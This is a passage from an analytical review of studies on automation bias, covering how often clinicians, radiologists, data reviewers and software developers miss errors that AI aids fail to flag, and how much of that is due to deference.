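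The false alarms also make it hard to say how much of the 28.7 points is due to deference. The interruptions, which stopped students to have them calculate a dose, offer a clue. They appeared only while a student was looking at drug information, so they show who opened the reference. Without alerts, 84 of the 120 students opened it in the interrupted case. With faulty alerts, 116 did, and 79.3% of them still missed the dangerous medicine.

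Those students still did some checking. The false alarm included a direct link to the drug information, so many of them were probably looking up the safe medicine the system had flagged. Some may have felt that this was enough double-checking. If the system had only failed to warn, without also raising a false alarm, students might have missed fewer problems, because they would have had more time for the other medicines, or more, because nothing would have prompted them to open the reference. The experiment did not include this condition.

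Neither complexity nor interruptions significantly affected how many errors students missed. This is weak evidence against the common view that people defer more when they are busy. The longer cases had eight medicines instead of three, but students without alerts missed about as many errors in both, so the extra material may not have made the task harder. The interruptions were also mild, because the half-finished order was still on the screen when students came back, so they could see where they had left off. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system worse when they had to remember the safe range for each reading than when the gauges marked it.

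The medical students missed 77.8% of the errors, compared with 41% for the students in the flight simulation, but the prescribing errors were hard to find even without alerts. Automation raised the miss rate by 38 percentage points in the flight experiment and by 29 in the prescribing experiment. The flight students therefore missed 39% of the problems they would have caught alone, and the medical students missed 56%.

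### Aids that miss problems and aids that raise false alarms

People who use an aid whose errors are mostly missed problems should learn to look for themselves when it gives no warning, while people who use one whose errors are mostly false alarms should learn to doubt its warnings. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people who monitored a simulated drone with the help of a collision-avoidance aid.

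According to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a set of slides by one of the experimenters, the aid was either perfectly reliable or 70% reliable. The less reliable aid's errors were misses, false alarms or a mixture. The researchers measured how often people agreed with the aid when it gave a signal (compliance) and when it gave none (reliance).

Earlier experiments had found that people rely less on an aid that misses problems and comply less with one that raises false alarms. False alarms are usually more noticeable than misses, which might have explained the difference. Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable and found the same pattern. The two aids lowered participants' trust by similar amounts.

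Meyer argued that people should make this adjustment, so the participants were not deferring blindly. But they could make it only because they found out about the misses, which people seldom do in ordinary work.

According to Yamani's notes, trust accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not their effect on reliance. If this holds elsewhere, asking people how much they trust a tool would reveal little about whether they check the cases it doesn't flag.

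People may distrust one aid because another is unreliable. In a separate experiment, reported in the master's thesis *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones at once. When one was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, although it was perfectly reliable. Experience with a bad tool may therefore make people check a good one more than they need to.

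Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high, and the older experiments have a similar problem. The cockpit aid failed to announce an event about once every eleven minutes. The prescribing alerts were faulty in half of the cases that had them, although the students had heard that the alerts were wrong only occasionally. Frequent failures give people more chances to notice that an aid misses things, and the drone experiment suggests they then rely on it less. People who use an aid that fails once a month may therefore defer to it more than these students did. Lyell and colleagues expect the same, citing research in which more accurate automation led to more automation bias.

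Other features of the experiments probably raised the miss rate. The medical students received two cinema vouchers whether or not their prescriptions would have harmed the imaginary patients, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. An experienced doctor might recognise a dangerous combination without an alert or a reference book, and has a real patient to worry about. Because these influences work in opposite directions and nobody has measured their sizes, neither 41% nor 77.8% can be used as an estimate of the miss rate in a real cockpit or ward, or even as an upper limit on it.

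## Reader studies of cancers that the software missed

Mammography studies come closer to professional work than the cockpit and prescribing experiments, because the participants read breast X-rays for a living and the images come from real patients.

A screening mammogram usually consists of two images of each breast. Software analyses them and marks regions that look suspicious. Modern AI systems typically give each region a score of up to 100 and outline it if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. A reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software can miss a cancer by marking nothing or by marking only healthy tissue.

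In a reader study, researchers ask readers to judge stored mammograms. Biopsies or years of follow-up have already shown which women had cancer, so the researchers can tell which judgments are correct. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer at a routine screening, so researchers include a much higher proportion of cancers than readers normally see. Without this enrichment, a reader might have to judge ten thousand cases to see a dozen cancers that the software had missed.

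### Software from before modern AI

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied R2 ImageChecker, an early program that marked most healthy cases as well as most cancers. The British trial of this program had already found that the marks did not significantly change readers' average sensitivity or specificity, but it included only about 16 cancers the software had missed.

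The researchers put together 60 new cases. Thirty had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's marks and recalled 52% of the cancers. The cases might simply have been hard, so 19 other readers judged them without the marks, and they recalled 68%.

These are the shares of decisions that were correct:

| Type of case | With the software | Without it |
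|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no mark | 94% | 88% |

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six of the most experienced unaided readers re-examined them, knowing where each one was, and Alberdi and colleagues used their answers to class six of the cancers as probably invisible. Without those six cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. On these figures, readers with the software missed 39% of the unmarked cancers they would have found alone, the same proportion as in the flight simulation, but this estimate is based on only five cancers.

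Leaving out all six may have been too cautious. The judges thought that hardly anyone would recall two of the cancers, and no reader using the software did, but six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. Some of those recalls were probably luck, because the unaided readers also recalled about one in eight healthy women.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the software recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women with correctly marked cancers. This would also happen if those readers were simply more reluctant to recall anyone. The 9-point gap for correctly marked cancers, which could itself be chance, gives a rough idea of how much such reluctance might matter. Subtracting it from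 the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers leaves 16 points, or 12 without the six doubtful cancers. The missing marks probably did harm, but perhaps only half as much as the gap between 21% and 46% would imply.

The program missed two-thirds of the cancers in the test set, compared with about 30% in the trial, and nobody told the readers. Of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the usual share of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. Without feedback, readers may not learn to be careful even when the software misses cancers very often.

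### Ten readers and 14 missed cancers

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided the problem of unmatched groups by having the same people read every case with and without a modern AI system. Ten readers from England's NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first judged 60 cases alone. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with Lunit's commercial system, which outlined every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds.

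The set contained 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, 14 cancers that it missed, 14 healthy cases with false alarms and six healthy cases that it correctly left alone. The main results concern the cases that the AI got wrong:

| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 false alarms | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
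| Length of a fixation on false alarms | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers that the software missed when reading without the AI, and five or six when reading with it. Readers using the AI therefore missed about 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have caught. The drop of 32 percentage points is relative to the same readers' unaided results on identical cases.

The study had only ten readers, but sensitivity probably fell for all of them. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's news report on the full study (published in Radiology in July 2026), gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity. That is the lowest value the test used by Taib and colleagues can produce with ten readers, and it occurs only when all ten change in the same direction. The small number of cancers is a bigger concern than the number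 of readers, because a different 14 might have been easier or harder to dismiss.

Readers recalled fewer healthy women with the AI, although its false marks should have led them to recall more if they were just following it. One possible reason is that the marks carried scores out of 100. A reader who is worried about a shadow may find a score of 10 reassuring, even though the software has marked it. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they worked alone, and only two did with the AI.

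Another possible reason is the order of the rounds. Everyone read without AI first, so anything that changed over the six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. Remembering the cases should have improved the second round, so it can't explain the missed cancers. But readers who had become more reluctant to recall anyone would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is the pattern in the table. Recalls fell by 18 points among the false alarms and by 32 among the missed cancers. If greater reluctance caused the whole 18-point fall and affected the missed cancers equally, the AI's failure to mark those cancers would explain only the other 14 points. The British trial of the older software avoided this problem by randomising which condition each reader did first.

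The eye tracking is some evidence against drift between rounds. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers who were tired or in a hurry in the second round would probably have looked differently at all the cases. This evidence isn't decisive, because a reader can become stricter about recalls without looking any differently.

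According to the passage that Hall quotes, readers searched less and paused less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so did not detect the cancer. The change in gaze looks too small to be the full explanation. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks, which at the rates in the table is about 12 fixations without AI and 11 with it. Losing one fixation in twelve would not normally make a reader miss nearly half of the cancers, unless it was the one that would have landed on the tumour. It seems more likely that readers saw many of these cancers and decided they were harmless because the AI had not marked them. If so, telling readers to search harder would do little, and the remedy has to address how they judge what they see.

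The test conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Two-thirds of the cases had cancer and the AI was wrong about nearly half of them, which should have encouraged readers to rely on their own judgment. Hall notes that the readers had little experience with AI, and those who use it daily may learn where it fails but may also come to trust it more. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned in an accompanying editorial that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might miss a change in its performance after a software update.

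Taib and colleagues recommend setting AI thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. This looks optimistic given their own figures, since even with the AI, the typical reader recalled about six in ten of the healthy women whose images had false marks (a specificity of 39%). Marks also take time to read, and cases with four or more took a median of 34 seconds, nine seconds longer than cases with none.

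### Deliberately wrong advice

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and colleagues created AI mistakes instead of collecting real ones. Six breast radiologists judged 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI advice, and finally with advice and a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The AI graded each case on a scale of suspicion like the one radiologists use, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of its grades by one step.

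In half of the altered cases, the radiologist saw the AI's grade before deciding and followed it 36.1% of the time. In the other half, the radiologist decided before seeing the AI's grade, and in 33.9% of those cases dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The second figure is stronger evidence of deference because the radiologist had already given the right answer unaided. In some of the 36.1% of cases, the radiologist might have chosen the wrong grade even without the AI.

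Both percentages cover all the altered grades together, so neither is a rate of missed cancers. Lowering the grade of a cancer can lead to an omission error, while raising the grade of a healthy case can lead to a commission error. A one-step change may not even affect whether the woman needs further tests. If radiologists resist false reassurance less than false alarms, as the NHS readers seemed to, the rate for cancers with lowered grades could be well above a third. It could equally be lower, because an obvious tumour is hard to dismiss.

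With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. This is encouraging, but the heatmap session always came last, after the radiologists had seen every case twice. The altered grades may also have been unusually easy to spot, because the researchers changed them after the AI had analysed the images, so the heatmap of the original analysis could conflict with the new grade. When an AI misses a tumour, its heatmap probably won't highlight it either.

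Experience helped only a little. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30%, although with two people in each group this could easily be chance. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, with 27 radiologists, showed a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review, very experienced readers graded 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These drops overstate the harm because the higher figures include the help that correct suggestions gave.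 Without unaided readings of the same cases, we can't tell how many omissions the wrong suggestions caused.

### Better results from looking at less of the breast

In other studies of the same kind of software, readers did better with it. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer.

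With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%), and they looked longer at the region with the cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). They were also more accurate, and the chance that they rated a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case rose from 93% to 97%. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Specificity and reading time hardly changed.

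Looking at less of the breast saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but it's dangerous when the cancer is somewhere else. Gommers and colleagues did not fill their set with AI failures, so their averages mostly reflect the first situation.

The strongest evidence on total misses comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in ordinary screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and marked suspicious regions for them.

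Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial establishes that AI did not make interval cancers much more common and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

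The rates imply that radiologists detected about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed, respectively. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from detecting more cancers at screening. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should contain similar numbers of cancers, but about 65 more were found in the AI group. Chance may explain some of the difference, but the control group probably also had cancers that radiologists missed and that had not yet caused symptoms. If so, the AI prevented more misses than the difference in interval cancers suggests. The benefit to the women is less certain, because some of these cancers may grow too slowly to do harm.

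### How both sets of results can hold

Under the model for the pair, AI can halve detection in one study and improve it in another because whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how many of the cancers the AI marks.

In the NHS readers' test set, the AI marked 26 cancers and missed 14, so a 17-point gain in sensitivity on the marked cancers would offset a 32-point loss on the missed ones. If the AI marked nine cancers in ten, a gain of less than four points on those would offset the same loss. The improvement that Gommers and colleagues found in 2025 could include a loss this large on the cancers their AI missed. If it missed a tenth of the cancers and sensitivity on those fell by 32 points, a gain of just under ten points on the rest would produce the overall rise of 5.5 points.

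Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts the NHS readers with a favourable study that appeared a week later, and argues that the human reader explains the difference. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists in that study to about that of breast specialists. Skill matters, because a reader who overlooks more cancers has more to gain from correct marks. But the two results don't require different kinds of reader, since the same radiologist could gain from the AI on some cancers and lose by it on others.

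Readers also have much to gain from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on about 116,000 NHS mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. On its own, the AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and it detected a quarter of the interval cancers. It still missed 46% of all cancers, but the harm from deferring to it is smaller than a 32-point loss on every missed cancer would imply, because many cancers that appear up to three years later are invisible at the screening and readers would have missed them anyway.

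People often answer worries about deference by saying that AI reduces missed cancers overall, and the evidence supports this for screening organised as in MASAI. If the AI failed to mark a tenth of the roughly 420 cancers in its group, and deference lowered radiologists' sensitivity on those 42 by 32 percentage points, deference would account for about 13 missed cancers among 53,000 women. Radiologists in that group still detected nearly 80 more cancers than those in the control group, and that figure already includes any loss from deference.

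The reply does not show that the loss is zero or unavoidable. The 13 women in this example would not be the ones the AI helped, and a programme that preserved its readers' independent judgement might detect their cancers too. The balance could also shift if the AI became less sensitive after a change of equipment and readers kept trusting it. The reply also may not apply to software that misses more cancers, or to readers who already find most of what the software marks.

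MASAI has not yet shown how many of the AI group's 82 interval cancers were missed because radiologists deferred to the AI. That requires knowing how radiologists perform without AI on mammograms it would have rated as low risk. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. They plan to test whether AI support reduces false alarms in low-risk cases and missed cancers in high-risk ones. The same data should also let them compare missed cancers in low-risk cases, where deference would show up. Even then, extra misses in the AI group could come from trusting the AI or from losing the second reader, because two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group.

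## Experiments with drafts, extracted data and code from generative AI

When mammography software finds nothing suspicious, the radiologist can at least see that the image has no marks. Generative AI, which writes text or code, usually gives no such sign when it leaves something out. If a doctor asks it to draft a reply to a patient and the draft omits necessary advice to go to hospital, the text reads as smoothly as a complete reply would.

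A doctor who checks each line of the draft against the patient's record can find false statements this way, but not omissions. To find those, the doctor has to go through the record and decide whether each fact belongs in the reply. That is most of the work of writing the reply, which the draft was meant to save.

The unaided baseline changes too, because a doctor without a draft has to write the reply, whereas a doctor without an alert system still checks the same prescription. An omission is therefore attributable to the AI if the doctor would have included the missing advice when writing alone. This baseline makes little sense for an error that the AI introduces, such as a misspelt drug name, because a doctor writing alone would never have met that error. It is fairer to compare the number of errors in finished texts written with and without AI. Few experiments on drafts make either comparison.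 Most give everyone the AI's output and count how many people fail to correct it, which measures how often people miss problems but not how many of those misses the AI caused.

### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington read 18 messages like those patients send through a clinic's website. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it.

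Four of the drafts had a serious flaw, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth failed to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis in a child and treated the illness as a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis is a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood, and it can kill within days.

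For each of the four flaws, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The average physician missed 66.6% of the flaws, and only one fixed all four.

Physicians missed the two omissions only slightly more often than the two stated errors, although one would expect omissions to be harder to catch. They missed about 28 of 40 chances to catch an omission (70%) and 26 of 40 to catch a stated error (65%), a difference well within chance. These totals are estimates because only the count for the ketoacidosis problem, one of the omissions, is exact: 15 of the 20 physicians missed it. At least 13 missed each of the other three flaws, and since the average miss rate across all four was about two-thirds, each of those counts must be close to 13.

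However, the comparison doesn't isolate omission errors, because the ketoacidosis draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses as well as leaving out an urgent warning. A physician could have caught the problem by disagreeing with that advice. More physicians might have missed it if everything in the draft had been correct and only the warning had been missing.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35–45%) sent each flawed draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each flaw, so at least four physicians per draft must have edited it but left the dangerous part in. Edits to a draft are therefore poor evidence that somebody checked it.

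The experiment had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many of these misses the AI caused. If 40% of physicians writing alone would also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug, the AI would account for 35 percentage points of the 75% miss rate. If 70% would have, it would account for only five. Medical Economics describes the child's signs as textbook, which favours the lower baseline, but how many busy physicians would notice them is a guess.

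Some of the misses may occur because proofreading is difficult. Shen (2026) compared radiology residents with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, at finding errors in emergency radiology reports. The model detected every critical omission, while the residents detected 25% and 50%. Of the other errors, the model found 92% and the residents found a third. The residents had no AI answer to defer to, yet they did about as badly as the physicians who reviewed the drafts. They also found omissions about as often as other errors.

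An AI draft could therefore cause omissions even among doctors who don't trust it, because they would be proofreading instead of writing. To separate this effect from deference, researchers could give another group the same drafts and say that a colleague wrote them. If that group missed just as many flaws, warning people not to trust AI would do little good.

In a survey after the experiment, 90% of the physicians called the AI drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. They had some reason to, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious flaw, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have made them less vigilant. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used such drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how often physicians send drafts unedited,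 but not the problem of missing context. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that this problem was common in drafts that Dartmouth researchers analysed using more than 146,000 real conversations.

### Discharge papers

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary of what happened and what should happen next. A doctor who reviews an AI draft of this summary has usually met the patient, which ought to help them spot errors. A randomised trial in a children's emergency department, posted as a preprint in October 2026, tested this with real patients. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives the trial's main results.

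The researchers randomly assigned 153 children either to papers that staff assembled from standard templates or to papers drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

How well they caught errors depended heavily on the type:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected by doctors |
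|---|---|---|
| Statement that the child's record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

With only 22 errors of each type, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of 12 is too large to be explained by chance. A likely reason is that an unsupported statement adds an event that never happened, which a doctor who has just seen the child will notice. A wrongly expanded abbreviation doesn't stand out. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve), and either looks natural in a medical document once the abbreviation is gone. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to go back to the original note.

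These are errors in what the AI wrote, so they belong to the borderline category of overlooked defects in a draft. Yesil doesn't report a detection rate for omissions. A doctor's memory of the child might help with omissions too, because it is an independent source to check the draft against. But the doctor would have to recall the missing fact, and may not think of it while reading a fluent account.

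The uncorrected abbreviations apparently did little harm. The researchers judged that none of the 117 final records had a discrepancy with serious consequences, and families understood the papers about equally well in both groups. Some doctors may have seen a wrong expansion and decided it wasn't worth fixing. But finding no serious discrepancy in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%, which would affect many children in a busy department.

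The trial had a group without AI drafts, so it could compare the finished papers. But it could not estimate how many of the 16 uncorrected expansions were due to deference, because template papers don't contain the AI's expansions.

A South Korean study came closer to measuring content omissions against unaided work. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, six emergency physicians produced 300 notes by hand and 300 with the help of AI drafts, from the same 50 cases. Raters scored the notes from 1 to 5:

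| Average completeness score | |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 4.03 |
| AI draft edited by a physician | 4.23 |
| AI draft before editing | 4.34 |

The physicians left out less with AI help than without it. Their editing made the drafts slightly less complete, perhaps because they cut details to keep the notes short. These results suggest that AI drafts reduce missing content overall, at least for notes that doctors otherwise write in a hurry. But a rare, dangerous omission would barely change the average completeness score. For example, a physician who always lists the patient's allergies when writing alone might overlook their absence from one AI draft in fifty.

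More complete notes can also contain more errors, since every additional statement could be wrong. NYU Langone Health in New York tried AI-written summaries on 100 hospital admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's text than of summaries by physicians, although senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones. Deference could explain the lighter editing, but so could the AI's errors being harder to spot than a colleague's. Drafts from older models seem to contain inventions about as often as omissions. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% omitted something clinically relevant.

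### Figures extracted from company reports

Reviewers of a long draft have to decide what to check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) removed that difficulty in *Bias in the Loop* by asking about one number at a time. They recruited 2,784 people online, showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, and asked questions such as whether the company's 2020 "Scope 3" emissions (indirect emissions, such as those from business travel) were 533, "according to the AI". Participants could find the answer on the same screen, along with the rules for choosing the right figure.

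The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without using AI, and copied the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The other seven counted towards the results, and four of them were wrong.

Even with a direct question and the source on the screen, reviewers caught 82% of the numbers with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the rules to find.

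Deference may not fully explain the 31%, since most people also rejected one of the AI's correct suggestions. The AI's figure from a BlackBerry table was right, but seeing this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of people accepted it. The rest seem to have found the rules confusing, and would probably have made many of the same mistakes without any suggestion. The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without AI suggestions, so it shows how often people missed errors but not how often the suggestions caused them to.

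One experiment compared two ways of reviewing AI suggestions. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to say that it was wrong. Those who had to type the correct value rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. This fits the idea that people check less, or at least object less, when objecting takes more effort.

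Beck and colleagues present this result in their abstract as a harmful shortcut, but the typing requirement did not lower overall accuracy. People who had to type a correction handled 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the others, and a model that adjusted for personal characteristics found no difference in accuracy. The requirement also made people less likely to reject correct values. Only three of the seven scored suggestions were correct, so false rejections must have fallen by nearly five percentage points or more for overall accuracy to rise by two. Having to type a correction seems to make people more reluctant to object, whether or not the suggestion is wrong. They then miss more errors but leave more correct data alone, so whether the requirement helps depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

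The same caution applies to the finding that attitudes to AI predicted performance best. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. Because four in seven suggestions were wrong, rejecting more of them indiscriminately would improve accuracy. A sceptic who rejected ten percentage points more of both the right and the wrong suggestions would be 1.4 points more accurate in this test. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, the same habit would lower accuracy by nine points, though the sceptic would still miss fewer errors.

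The researchers also had survey answers for only 1,230 of the 2,784 people. They measured attitudes without changing them, so although choosing sceptical reviewers might raise detection, the results don't show that making trusting reviewers more sceptical would do the same.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve performance, but it was worth an average of only 7.5 pence per person on top of a £1.95 fee, so this is weak evidence about the effect of larger incentives. It also made no clear difference whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which is harder to explain if people adjust their checking to the AI's record. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each suggestion afresh. If they judged each one afresh, their misses came more from not knowing the answer than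 from growing complacent.

### Code review with an AI reviewer's comments

Before a company adds new code to its software, another developer usually reads it and comments on any problems. AI programs now write such comments too. These comments are more like marks on a mammogram than like a finished draft, because they point to only some lines, and the developer may assume the rest are fine.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment on AI-assisted code review. They planted 48 defects, ranging from misleading documentation and duplicated code to logic errors, in six small programs, each in two programming languages. Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience wrote 72 reviews, divided equally between three conditions. The developers worked unaided in the first condition and started from comments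 by ChatGPT (GPT-4) in the second. In the third, they started from comments that covered every planted defect. The researchers had written these comments but told the developers that they came from an AI.

ChatGPT's comments covered an average of 42% of the planted defects. Developers who started from those comments still found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone.

This looks like a clear case of deference. Whether it is depends on which defects the AI had flagged, and Tufano and colleagues don't report detection separately for the ones it missed. Treating their averages as if they described 100 defects, at least two accounts fit:

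| | Found with AI | Found alone, if both groups are equally hard | Found alone, if the AI flags the easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 defects the AI flags | 42 | 21 | 40 |
| 58 defects the AI misses | 8 | 29 | 10 |
| All 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the first account, the AI helps developers find 21 defects but makes them miss 21 others that they would have found. In the second, it helps them find almost nothing they would have missed without it, and causes only two misses. Both accounts give the same total, so the published results don't show how many omissions are attributable to the AI, even though the experiment had the comparison group that most studies of drafts lack. The data are public, so someone could calculate the number by comparing the groups on only the defects that ChatGPT left out.

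The developers' behaviour suggests that the first account is closer to the truth than the second. Those working alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those with ChatGPT's comments covered 371 and mostly stayed near the lines it had pointed out. In one program, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three developers with ChatGPT's comments raised only three such issues.

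Developers who started from ChatGPT's comments still searched for issues themselves. Their reviews listed an average of 11.8 issues. They had kept about 7.1 of these from the AI and added the other 4.7 themselves, fewer than the 7.7 listed by developers working alone. Part of this drop is harmless, because a developer has no need to report an issue that the AI has already listed.

The extra issues they got from ChatGPT in return were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the seriousness of the issues from 1 to 3, giving the planted defects an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's extra issues 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments suggested adding an explanation to code that was already easy to follow. ChatGPT also missed some serious defects, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

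Developers with ChatGPT's comments averaged 56 minutes, compared with 42 for those working alone. The difference could be chance, but laziness doesn't explain the result well. They seem to have spent the time reading and verifying what the AI had written. If so, its comments may have caused misses by using up attention, as false marks may do on a mammogram. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues that shows this attention is limited, since reviewers were more likely to find the same bug when its file came first in the list.

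With 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment also can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's comments on the odds of finding a defect is almost exactly zero, but the uncertainty runs from halving those odds to doubling them. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and a newer one would presumably flag more than 42% of such defects, which would raise the total that developers find even if they deferred just as much. When the comments covered every defect, the final reviews usually did too. But because those comments left nothing out, that condition can't show whether developers would find the last few defects that a very good AI reviewer misses.

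*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) isolates the effect of believing that AI was involved. Participants reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. Some segments of the code were labelled as the work of an invented AI tool, and other participants saw the same segments without the label. The experiment on patient messages lacked this kind of control. Judging by the paper's title, people spent more time on the labelled code and scrutinized it no less. That is some evidence against the idea that people relax as soon as they know an AI wrote something, though the label may also have reminded them to be careful. The participants had no comments from an AI reviewer, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have searched beyond the lines that such comments flag.

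Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers see the AI's comments only after writing their own, but developers may not welcome this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a study at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to have the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

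## Evidence from everyday use: audits, usage records, surveys and incidents

Evidence from everyday work rarely includes known correct answers or a comparison group working without AI, but the AI failures it records were not staged. Some of the most detailed evidence is about AI scribes, programs that turn the audio of a medical consultation into a draft note for the clinician to review and sign.

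### What auditors find missing from AI-written notes

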